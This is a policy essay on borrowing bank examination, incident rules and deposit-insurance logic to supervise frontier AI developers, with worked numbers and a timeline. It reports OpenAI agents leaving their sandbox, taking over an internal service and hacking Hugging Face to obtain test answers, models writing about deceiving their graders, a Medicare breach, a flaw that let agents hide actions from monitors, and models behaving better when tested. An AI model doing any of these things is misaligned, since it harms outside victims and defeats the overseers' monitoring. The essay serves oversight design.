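The examiners' location probably matters less than how much attention they give one company. An off-site team would learn much of what a resident team learns if it followed the same developer all year, received its monitoring data every week and could ask questions at any time. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Such teams are expensive, but there are few frontier developers, and covering five of them with teams of 20 would take only 100 people.

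### Safeguards that grow with the risk

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), borrows from the rules that regulators wrote after the 2007–2009 financial crisis. Many of those rules deal with dangers that build up at several banks at once, which an examiner inside one bank may not notice. The paper applies the rules to internal deployment, a developer's use of its own AI systems inside the company.

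Developers and outside testers would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs that a system was avoiding oversight. A government clearing house would pass each report to a group of specialists with a response plan already in place. In the American version, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, would receive the reports. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models, would assess them. Neither agency can currently compel developers to report, so Mehta would start with a voluntary pilot.

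How strict a developer's safeguards had to be would depend on three scores. The first, "effective compute-at-risk", estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the computing power used in training. *A* measures the model's autonomy and *R* its reach, or how many systems and people it could affect, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose *C* is 100 units and *A* is 0.8. If the developer keeps the model in an isolated test environment, with an *R* of 0.1, the score is 8. If the developer then connects the model to many of its other systems and *R* rises to 0.5, the score is 40. The developer would have to tighten its safeguards even though the model had not changed.

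The second score counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave:

CRTH = Σ *h* × *ι* × *α*

Here *h* is a tester's hours, *ι* is her independence and *α* is her access. In Mehta's illustrative weights, *α* is 1 for full access and 0.2 for access only through the model's ordinary interface. So 1,000 hours by completely independent testers using only the ordinary interface would count as 200, while 1,000 hours by testers with full access and an independence weight of 0.5 would count as 500. A developer could therefore improve its score by giving the same testers more access, which is sensible to reward.

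The third score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A developer with poor scores might have to isolate the model, restrict its tools, deploy it more slowly or commission more audits.

Mehta expects companies to game these scores, as banks gamed capital rules with 364-day credit lines, and proposes standard tables and outside audits to limit this. The damage formula would also give a perfectly isolated model a score of zero, so the paper adds a minimum value for *R*. The minimum would need to be high, since in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which was not part of their assigned task.

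AI developers have no equivalent of the balance sheet, which an auditor can check and from which a bank's capital ratio is calculated, and Mehta accepts that the scores might give false assurance. Mehta also acknowledges that once a dangerous system had spread, nobody could do what a central bank does as lender of last resort.

### An industry body under a government agency

Unlike banks, brokerage firms in the United States must all belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for its members, examines them and punishes violations. Members' fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can change them.

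*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposed a similar body for AI. Thomas thinks developers neglect safety because each fears losing customers to less careful rivals, and he cites Anthropic's decision to drop a safety commitment while competitors were "blazing ahead". If every developer had to follow the same rules, each would lose fewer customers by being careful. By July, Google had adopted the structure in its policy framework, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly helped develop a version for the White House.

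*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives a detailed plan for a FINRA-style body that would oversee any company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Independent members would outnumber industry members on its board by two or three. Its staff would examine developers' training and monitoring, and even models meant only for internal use would have to pass safety tests. The staff could require more tests or stricter monitoring, while the supervising agency could suspend a model or impose a large fine. A levy on companies that sell computing power would cover the cost.

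American developers would help elect the board's industry members, and an antitrust exemption would let them agree on safety standards with their rivals. This comes closer to an exchange than Wills's licence does. But Thomas's body might have only a dozen members, compared with more than 3,000 firms in FINRA, so each would have far more influence over it. Thomas relies on the independent board members, whistleblower protections and the supervising agency to limit this influence.

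In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy worry about an evaluator that depends on developers' fees. They compare it to the credit-rating agencies that, before the financial crisis, took payment from the issuers whose securities they rated. They would use only neutral money to define what "safe" means, and let the industry pay for shared testing tools. They would also have each developer commit to funding and access in the same agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. Such an agreement would be useful whichever institution does the examining, because companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time.

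### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

The nearest existing arrangement began as a developer's promise. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for every frontier company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". These embedded evaluators would check whether the company was following its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess both its training methods and its finished products. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent and immediately committed Anthropic to providing this access. Nolan (2026) reported the commitment on 12 September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

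Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement for evaluators.

On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Banks, by contrast, cannot refuse examiners, and supervisory agencies decide whom to send.

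Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

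Other evaluators work under tighter limits. SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though one source said Anthropic had since become more open.

Unlike a bank examiner, who can order a bank to fix a weakness but generally has to keep it secret, METR can tell the public what it finds but cannot order Anthropic to do anything. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a commentary from October, METR has already questioned the methods behind the company's risk report, while agreeing that the risk was low. Publicity may put useful pressure on a company that cares about its reputation for safety, but it would probably have less effect on a company without such a reputation.

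Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, likewise said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic spelled out METR's right to publish, which makes METR more independent than Gyges feared but doesn't address the other objections.

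A law could make the access harder to revoke. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei included embedded evaluators among five elements he wants in federal legislation. Congress already had a related bill, the Frontier Act. Hughes says it would require the largest developers to hire federally approved evaluators for continuing safety reviews. He objects that companies would still be hiring their own examiners. Wallison's plan for private bank monitors at least gave insurers a reason to punish the choice of a lax monitor, but no one would have that role under the bill as Hughes describes it.

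### Examination without insurance

| Plan | Who examines | What they can order | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wills | Public servants | Delays, changes to a system, loss of a licence | Permission to train large models |
| Hughes | A new government office | Stress tests and correction of weaknesses | Nothing new |
| Mehta | A government clearing house and specialist groups | Stricter safeguards as risk scores worsen | Looser safeguards when progress slows |
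| Thomas | An industry body under a federal agency | More tests, monitoring and, through the agency, suspension | A vote for board members and an antitrust exception |
| Anthropic's arrangement | METR | Nothing | No government benefit |

All five copy some part of bank examination, but none includes anything like deposit insurance or central-bank lending. A government that offers developers nothing in return for supervision has to compel them to take part or rely on their goodwill. Wills and Thomas would compel them, while the White House accord relies on goodwill, as Mehta's pilot would.

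Anthropic's decision shows that a developer may accept outside scrutiny without a government benefit, perhaps because it expects something else in return. In his November essay, Amodei writes that responsible practices help the company recruit, and that rivals then become more interested in copying them. That might bring in a few companies, but examiners would most need to see the companies that care least about such a reputation.

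Unlike the FDIC, an AI supervisor that provided no insurance would lose no money of its own if it overlooked a danger, so its incentive to be careful would depend more on its legal duties and the character of its staff.

### Skill, secrets and political pressure

Critics doubt that officials would understand what they were examining. *Experts Everywhere* cites the 2023 bank failures, when examiners supposedly missed the elementary mistake of borrowing short-term and lending long-term. The criticism is partly fair, but Silicon Valley Bank's examiners were also slow to act on the weaknesses they did find, and examiners with more expertise would not necessarily have acted sooner.

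Pay is a more practical obstacle. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, and doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn that much. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* makes a similar argument for using the industry's money. At that salary, 100 examiners would cost $100 million a year, less than a tenth of FINRA's budget, which the industry could easily afford. Wills replies that government can attract people by offering public service and real authority. He may be right about some of them, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that few people can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, and that the science is unsettled. Higher salaries could draw those people from other employers but would not quickly increase their number.

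Secrecy is a harder problem. *Experts Everywhere* argues that the government cannot keep AI secrets from China or from its own leakers, and the theft of bank information from the Comptroller's email lends the argument some support. An industry body would face the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues expect any organisation with early access to every developer's models to become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

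Mehta would therefore leave model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), user data and commercially sensitive details out of the reports. Examiners could also study the most sensitive material at the developer's offices, as bank examiners can now do with network diagrams. A thief would then not find the weights on a government server. But a report explaining how to make a model design a weapon might be dangerous on its own, and examiners would have to write down the method for their superiors to act on it.

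Critics also fear that officials would use their discretion for political ends. Mehta takes this more seriously than most proponents do, warning that a supervisor could punish developers that had fallen out of favour, force them to help intelligence agencies, or demand backdoors into their systems. Mehta recommends legal limits on the use of reported data, court review, and an expiry date after which the scheme would lapse unless legislators renewed it. Conti-Brown and Werbach would protect expert staff but let the president remove their leaders. Thomas notes that presidents can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, and prefers a private board with the sole power to dismiss its members. The president would still control the agency that approved the board's rules and budget, though Thomas would let courts review disputes between the agency and the board.

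Officials can already pressure AI developers without a supervisory agency. Thomas recounts that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI, and the government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Thomas sees this as a reason to replace improvisation with settled procedures. Formal duties and a right of appeal would make such pressure easier to challenge in court, but with examiners inside every developer, the government would also know much more about where to apply it.

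## What would examiners look at inside an AI developer, and could they act in time?

Bank examiners read loan files because bad loans are the usual cause of bank failures. At an AI developer, the main danger comes from the models it runs, some of which the public never sees. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face in July 2026, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, also points out that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to do more testing inside developers, but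 the dates of the attack support it.

### The books of an AI developer

Most of what a bank examiner reads has a rough counterpart in a developer's records.

| At a bank | At an AI developer | What an examiner could check | What she would have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of loans | List of models running inside the company and what each is allowed to do | Whether the list matches the settings on the company's systems | That nobody is running a model that isn't listed |
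| Valuations and stress tests | Results of safety tests | Whether a repeated test gives the same result | That the model behaves the same way outside tests |
| Record of missed payments | Log of incidents and near misses | What staff did after each alarm | That staff noticed and recorded every incident |
| Loan officers' notes | Reasoning traces, the text a model writes as it works through a task | What the model wrote before it did something odd | That the text reflects what led to the action |
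| Vault and network security | Controls that isolate and monitor models | Whether the monitors are switched on, and whether hired attackers can get past the controls | That no undiscovered flaw remains |
| Cash ledger | Record of computing use | Whether it fits the company's chips and electricity bills | What the computing was for |

Suppose an examiner picks a model that the developer lists as an experimental system with no internet access. She finds in the network records that it has reached several outside websites. The incident log shows that an engineer noticed this three weeks ago and closed the case the same day. She asks him how he concluded that this was harmless. She doesn't need a special theory of AI to ask this, and she may learn a good deal from his answer about how the company treats warnings.

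An examiner would have more trouble confirming an AI developer's records than a bank's. A bank examiner can compare a bank's account of a loan with the borrower's tax return or the county's land register. What a model does inside a company usually leaves traces only on that company's systems. Computing use is a partial exception, because chip suppliers, cloud companies and electricity companies keep their own records.

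Another weakness of safety tests is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, and it may do so again if an examiner repeats the test. Records of the model's ordinary work are therefore valuable, and reasoning traces are currently the most revealing of these. When OpenAI searched its models' traces after the Hugging Face attack, it found that the models had written openly about trying to deceive the software that graded them. But such a search can find only the deception that a model writes down. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo began a four-month project inside OpenAI in November 2026, and one of the project's four questions is whether reasoning about undermining oversight would be detectable at all.

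Examiners would also have far too much to read. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data for past misbehaviour. If only a millionth of that were text worth reading, it would come to 50 gigabytes. A hundred examiners who each read a megabyte a day, or roughly two novels, would need 500 days to finish. OpenAI uses its own AI models for the search, and examiners would have to use AI too. If they borrowed the developer's models, they would be relying on the systems they were inspecting, so they would need their own search tools and samples they chose themselves.

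### Leaving the weights where they are

Examiners can answer most of these questions without access to a model's weights. When they do need the weights, for instance to study what happens inside the model as it runs, they should use them on the developer's premises.

A stolen loan file reveals a bank's secrets, but someone who steals an AI model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards for as long as he likes. Suppose thieves have a 2 per cent chance each year of stealing weights from any one well-guarded site. Keeping a second copy on a government server raises the yearly chance of theft to almost 4 per cent (1 − 0.98²). If the government kept copies from five developers on the same server, one theft could take all five. After the breach at the Comptroller's office, the banking agencies accepted that extra copies add risk, even for much less dangerous material.

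OpenAI has tried an arrangement of this kind with outside researchers. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one person to study OpenAI's monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that "never left the premises". The researchers found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they did not verify this. They also agreed to publish only a broad summary.

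On-site inspection gives the developer some control over what examiners see. The developer could prepare for their tests, or show them a tamer version of a model than the one its staff use. To detect a substitution, examiners could record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. They could keep this code and later check that the developer was still running the same model. Keeping the tests secret would be harder, because they run on the developer's machines.

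### A hundred examiners

If regulators assigned each of five AI developers a team as large as those the Federal Reserve assigned to the eight biggest bank groups in 2014, they would need 75 to 100 examiners in all.

This estimate is probably too low. The eight bank teams had 120 to 160 people between them, while the Federal Reserve's whole supervisory staff numbered about 4,500 in 2015, according to a paper by Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend. Most of the others supervised other banks, but some were specialists and lawyers whom the teams could call on. A new AI agency would have to hire its own specialists and lawyers. If it hired one for every resident examiner, it would need 150 to 200 staff.

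Today's outside teams are much smaller. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo has six at OpenAI. Jacob Krell, the security specialist who doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer, told Global Security Mag that they would spend most of their time just keeping up with the company's documents. In the METR and Redwood exercise, two people found serious flaws in three weeks, though the exercise doesn't show how many they missed. Access also matters. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

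Examiners' pay would be a small expense by the industry's standards. At the $1 million a year that Thomas estimates for a good AI engineer, 100 examiners would cost $100 million a year. OpenAI says its search for past misbehaviour costs more than $500,000 a day, which would come to over $180 million in a year. If Congress allowed examiners only $250,000, still generous for a government job, the agency would save $75 million a year, but every examiner could quadruple her salary by joining a developer.

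That would make capture more likely, and so would the small number of firms. A bank examiner who offends one bank can still hope to work for thousands of others, but an AI examiner who offends one of five developers has lost a fifth of the best-paid employers in her field. A cooling-off period would have to cover all five, which would deter many of the people the agency most needs. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess, which is a sensible minimum but does not address future salaries.

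Rotation also works less well with five firms. An examiner who moves from one developer to another every few years takes her knowledge of the first company's research with her. Reuters has reported that developers already worry that outside evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. They would have more reason to worry about an examiner whose job required her to visit all of them. An agency that suspended one developer's most important model might also interrupt a fifth of the country's frontier research, perhaps including work the government relied on. Its leaders would hesitate to do that, even if nobody had captured them.

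### Nothing like a capital ratio

The comparison with banking is weakest when examiners have to decide how worried to be. A bank's capital ratio is an imperfect guide to its condition, but everyone agrees roughly what it measures, and a ratio of zero means the owners' money is gone. An AI developer has no agreed measure of how close it is to a disaster, and setting aside money to absorb losses would not stop a model from misbehaving. Mehta proposes three scores to fill this gap, but nobody has shown that a developer with good scores is less likely to have a serious accident.

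To show that, researchers would need accidents to study. The FDIC began with about 13,000 insured banks and handled 668 failures in its first fifty years, or roughly one bank in a thousand each year. This was enough to compare the banks that failed with those that survived. Suppose that five frontier developers have each operated for four years without a catastrophe. If each had the same chance *p* of one in any year, the probability of this clean record would be

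(1 − *p*)²⁰

The probability is about 82 per cent if *p* is 1 per cent, and still about 5 per cent if *p* is 14 per cent. The record gives us some reason to doubt that the annual risk is above 14 per cent, but we can't tell from it whether the risk is one in ten or one in a million. Even this conclusion assumes that the fifth year's models will be no more dangerous than those of the first four, which few people in the industry believe.

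Supporters of bank-style supervision reply that if nobody knows how to measure the risk, nobody can write a good rule about it, so the government needs officials who can use their judgment in each case.

The reply is right about detailed rules. A limit on a badly chosen score would give developers something to game and might not make anyone safer. But examiners need feedback to develop good judgment. Bank examiners learn which loans are dangerous by seeing thousands go bad, while an AI examiner would have seen only a few incidents at a few companies. She would also have trouble persuading anyone else. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners could point to capital figures, liquidity tests and a century of bank runs, and their superiors still wanted more evidence. An AI examiner who could say only that a model's behaviour troubled her would have a much weaker case.

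The lack of a risk measure is a good argument for giving examiners wide access, but a weaker one for leaving every decision to their discretion, because some useful rules need no estimate of how close a developer is to disaster. A rule could require developers to monitor every test in which a powerful model can use software tools, or require staff to stop a test when a model gets out of its isolated environment. Examiners can check whether a company has obeyed such a rule without proving that a catastrophe was likely.

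### Seven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face

Both rules would have applied at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. While the company was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, its agents attacked Hugging Face to try to get the answers to the test. The dates come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and finds that agents have reached the internet without permission |
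| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to one of the tests, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and they block the routes they know about |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered a security incident |
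| 19–20 July | Another alert prompts an investigation, and OpenAI links its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI had its first warning almost seven weeks before the attack and identified its agents a week after the attack ended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the May warning never reached the leaders who handled the July outage. Those leaders treated the outage as a security problem and did not realise how much the agents had been communicating.

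A resident examiner might have made the connection because she would have belonged to neither team. If she had received both incident reports, she could have asked on 6 July whether this was the same behaviour as in May, and whether the tests should resume before someone had explained it. But at the time the two reports were presumably among a great many others, and the company's own specialists had looked at the June alert and decided that the test could continue. She would have needed the confidence to overrule them and the power to keep the tests from resuming. If she had needed her superiors' approval first, she would have had about two days to get it, whereas bank supervisors spent almost seven months drafting an informal agreement with Silicon Valley Bank.

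Once the attack began, on a Saturday, she could have done almost nothing. OpenAI did not know about it either.

The examiner would have had a better chance of helping months earlier, by asking for a list of tests that ran without monitoring. OpenAI had software that read its models' reasoning traces and raised an alarm when it found something dangerous. The software covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight. Still, a list made in April would probably have included these tests, and the examiner could have asked why the company wasn't monitoring its most aggressive ones.

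OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or testing. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. No government agency could decide that quickly, so the power to stop a model has to stay with people at the company, or eventually with software. An examiner can check that the alarms work, that the people on call have the authority to stop a run, and that they used it the last time an alarm went off.

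She could also choose what to investigate afterwards. When a bank's failure costs the insurance fund heavily, an inspector general decides how far back to look. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to review the attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the warning in May, the advice on 27 June and the week it took to identify the agents. The public therefore knows about those decisions mostly from OpenAI, which deserves some credit for publishing facts that embarrass it.

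### The Medicare portal and the 36-hour rule

The other case from that summer involved a delay in telling the victim. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says it saw no personal health records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company learned of the breach in August, while reviewing past training incidents, and notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by writing to a publicly listed email address. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts first, and agreed that without the email the breach might never have come to light.

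American banks have much less time. Since May 2022, they have had to notify their main federal supervisor of a serious computer incident within 36 hours of determining that it has occurred, under the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021). The incident must have actually harmed a computer system or its data, and must have materially disrupted the bank's business or be reasonably likely to do so. The agencies first proposed a broader definition that included potential harm and violations of a bank's own security policies, but dropped both after banks and others complained that they would have to track a great many trivial events.

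This rule would have done little for Australian or American authorities if they had copied it word for word. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the next, so it would have met the deadline. It might not have had to report at all, because the rule covers disruption to a firm's own business and the attack mostly harmed someone else. The same limit would have excluded the Medicare breach. The May warning involved a violation of OpenAI's own restrictions, a kind of event the agencies chose to leave out.

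A version for AI developers would have to cover harm to outsiders, and near misses such as a model reaching the internet without permission. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to report the events of 5 July by about 7 July, the day it resumed the tests and four days before the attack. The Australian government would have heard about the Medicare breach at least a week sooner, and perhaps more than a month, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. The agency would also receive a lot of reports, since OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, and near misses would add many more reports. Banks had a fair point about trivial events, since a near miss at a bank is usually one more failed burglary, but a near miss at an AI developer may be the first sign that a new model can do something its makers thought impossible.

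A deadline can start only after someone notices the problem, so under any of these rules the Medicare breach would have stayed unreported from 18 June until August. Better monitoring shortens the delay in noticing. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that OpenAI now watches models in training as they work, and that this let it tell the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours.

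A resident examiner would probably have learned of the Medicare breach when OpenAI did, unless she had found it first by searching the logs. She could then have pressed the company to tell the Australians at once. But if she worked for an American agency under secrecy rules like those for banks, she might not have been free to tell them herself. The developer would therefore need to have the legal duty to warn a victim. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, which the Australian government is considering.

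## What could a government offer AI developers in place of deposit insurance?

An examiner needs access to a company to ask why it isn't monitoring its riskiest tests. Banks grant that access in exchange for federal deposit insurance, without which few could attract depositors. AI developers have no depositors, and those that have admitted outside evaluators have largely set the terms themselves. A government that wanted better terms could try offering developers some other benefit in return.

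### Why deposit insurance works as payment

Four properties make deposit insurance effective as something to offer banks in exchange for access. Banks benefit from it every day, because depositors can leave at any time. Private firms cannot match it, as the collapse of Ohio's privately run fund showed in 1985. The government can withdraw it or charge more for it. It also exposes the government to a loss that examination helps to avoid, which gives the insurer its own reason to keep examining banks.

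The table compares deposit insurance with eight things a government might offer an AI developer. The scores are rough, and several depend on how Congress writes the law.

| Benefit | Valuable every day? | Beyond private firms? | Can the government withdraw or reprice it? | Does examination help the government avoid a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit insurance, for comparison | Yes, depositors can always leave | Yes | Partly, since ending it may close the bank | Yes, fewer failed banks to pay for |
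| Public cover for catastrophic losses | Partly, it matters most to investors | Yes, for the largest losses | Yes, at each renewal | Yes, fewer disasters to pay for |
| Protection from lawsuits | Partly, it matters most after an accident | Yes | Partly, if the law attaches conditions | No, victims bear the loss |
| Relief from state law | Yes, it lowers compliance costs | Yes | Partly, if the relief expires | No |
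| Permission to release or export models | Yes, sales depend on it | Yes | Yes, but abruptly | No |
| Security help | Yes, thieves may strike at any time | Partly, companies lack classified intelligence | Hardly, since withdrawal would help thieves | Partly, a theft could harm national security |
| Power and computing | Yes, while both are scarce | Partly, only governments issue permits | Partly, but not easily once a site is running | No, unless public money paid for it |
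| Government contracts | Yes, for companies that have them | No, private customers pay too | Yes | Partly, agencies rely on the models |
| Emergency finance | No, it matters mainly in a crisis | Partly, investors also lend | Yes, until the government commits the money | Yes, but the loss comes from bad business, not dangerous models |

### Public cover for disasters

The closest equivalent to deposit insurance would be for the government to cover losses too large for private insurers. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re will cover errors by AI models up to $50 million. Insurers specialising in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions. These insurers have a commercial interest in high estimates, but Anthropic gave a similar warning in its IPO filing. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s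 IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the company's acknowledgement that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

A government could offer to cover AI losses that hit many businesses at the same time. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways in which AI could cause losses across several lines of insurance at once. If thousands of businesses rely on one model and it fails, they may all claim in the same week. A government can borrow to pay such claims, while an insurer may run out of money.

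Congress has subsidised a dangerous new industry in this way before. In 1957 it promised up to $500 million of public money to cover damage from a nuclear accident, on top of $60 million of private insurance, and capped reactor owners' liability. It later replaced most of the public cover with a pool that every reactor owner must pay into after a serious accident.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies, which would enforce standards and review members' incidents. Each company would have money at stake in the others' behaviour, so it would have a reason to want them examined. But a handful of developers cannot spread a loss as widely as the owners of about a hundred nuclear reactors can. If one of five developers caused a $100 billion disaster and went bankrupt, each of the other four would owe $25 billion.

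A public insurer would also struggle to set premiums. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This could produce useful estimates of what a given disaster would cost, but it would help less in estimating the disaster's likelihood, which affects the premium just as much.

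Disaster cover would give the government less leverage than deposit insurance does. A bank that lost its insurance would start losing customers the same day, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI grew very large without adequate cover for catastrophes. But because a developer could survive losing its cover, the government could more credibly threaten to withdraw it.

### When would a developer accept?

Suppose a developer's models have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster that costs other people $20 billion. The developer would owe the full amount and could pay it. It spends $150 million a year on precautions, without which the chance would be 2 per cent. The precautions are worth the money because they reduce the damages it can expect to pay by $200 million a year.

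The government offers to pay all damages above the first $2 billion. In return it wants $60 million a year and access for its examiners. The cover is worth 1 per cent of $18 billion, or $180 million a year. Dealing with examiners takes $20 million of staff time, and their questions delay new models by six days a year, at a cost of $10 million a day. As with a bank, the developer joins if the benefit exceeds the fee plus the cost of supervision:

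180 > 60 + 80

The developer accepts, and is $40 million a year better off. If the examiners caused eleven days of delay, supervision would cost $130 million and the developer would decline. It would also decline if its managers put the chance of a disaster at only 0.5 per cent, because the cover would then seem worth $90 million. A developer with only $5 billion to lose would have even less reason to join, because bankruptcy already limits its losses. The cover would save it at most $3 billion in a disaster, which is worth $30 million a year. A voluntary scheme could therefore miss both overconfident developers and those that could not compensate their victims.

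The cover also makes precautions worth less to the developer. Once the government bears most of the loss, precautions save the developer only 1 per cent of $2 billion, or $20 million a year, but still cost $150 million. The developer will save money by dropping them unless examiners stop it.

| Millions of dollars a year | No scheme | Cover, and examiners enforce the precautions | Cover, and the developer drops the precautions |
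|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 1 per cent | 1 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Spending on precautions | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Damages the developer expects to pay | 200 | 20 | 40 |
| Fee and cost of supervision | 0 | 140 | 140 |
| Developer's total cost | 350 | 310 | 180 |
| Government's expected payments, less the fee | 0 | 120 | 300 |
| Expected harm to other people, before compensation | 200 | 200 | 400 |

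The developer gains $40 million a year if the examiners do their job and $170 million if they don't, so an enthusiastic response to the government's offer might mean that the developer expects weak examinations.

Even with competent examiners, the government in this example spends $120 million a year, plus the examiners' salaries, without making a disaster any less likely than before. The scheme would be worthwhile only if the examiners found dangers the company had missed. If they reduced the chance of disaster to 0.5 per cent, the expected harm would fall to $100 million and the government's net payments to $30 million.

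### Protection from lawsuits

Suppose Congress instead freed the developer from paying damages above $2 billion. This would be worth the same $180 million a year to the developer, and would reduce its incentive to take precautions by the same amount. But in a disaster the victims would lose $18 billion, and the government would owe them nothing. An agency would save on salaries by never sending an examiner. Congress might decide to compensate the victims anyway, but it would not have had to set money aside for them or ask each year whether the risk was growing.

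Congress could make the protection conditional, so that a developer would lose it by hiding information from examiners. This would reward candour, but the government would still have less reason than an insurer to read what the developer disclosed.

Some people in both government and the industry oppose a legal shield because they think the risk of being sued is what makes developers careful, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*. Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. A House Democrat has also drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Stronger liability would make public insurance more attractive to developers, since they have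 no reason to insure against damages they would never have to pay.

### The dispute over a federal backstop

A developer might also want the government to help it borrow. In early November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that federal loan guarantees could support the company's spending on data centres, which it expected to exceed $1 trillion. She said guarantees would "really drop the cost of the financing" (SpaceDaily, *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea*, 2025). She soon withdrew the suggestion, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point" (Quartz, *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*).

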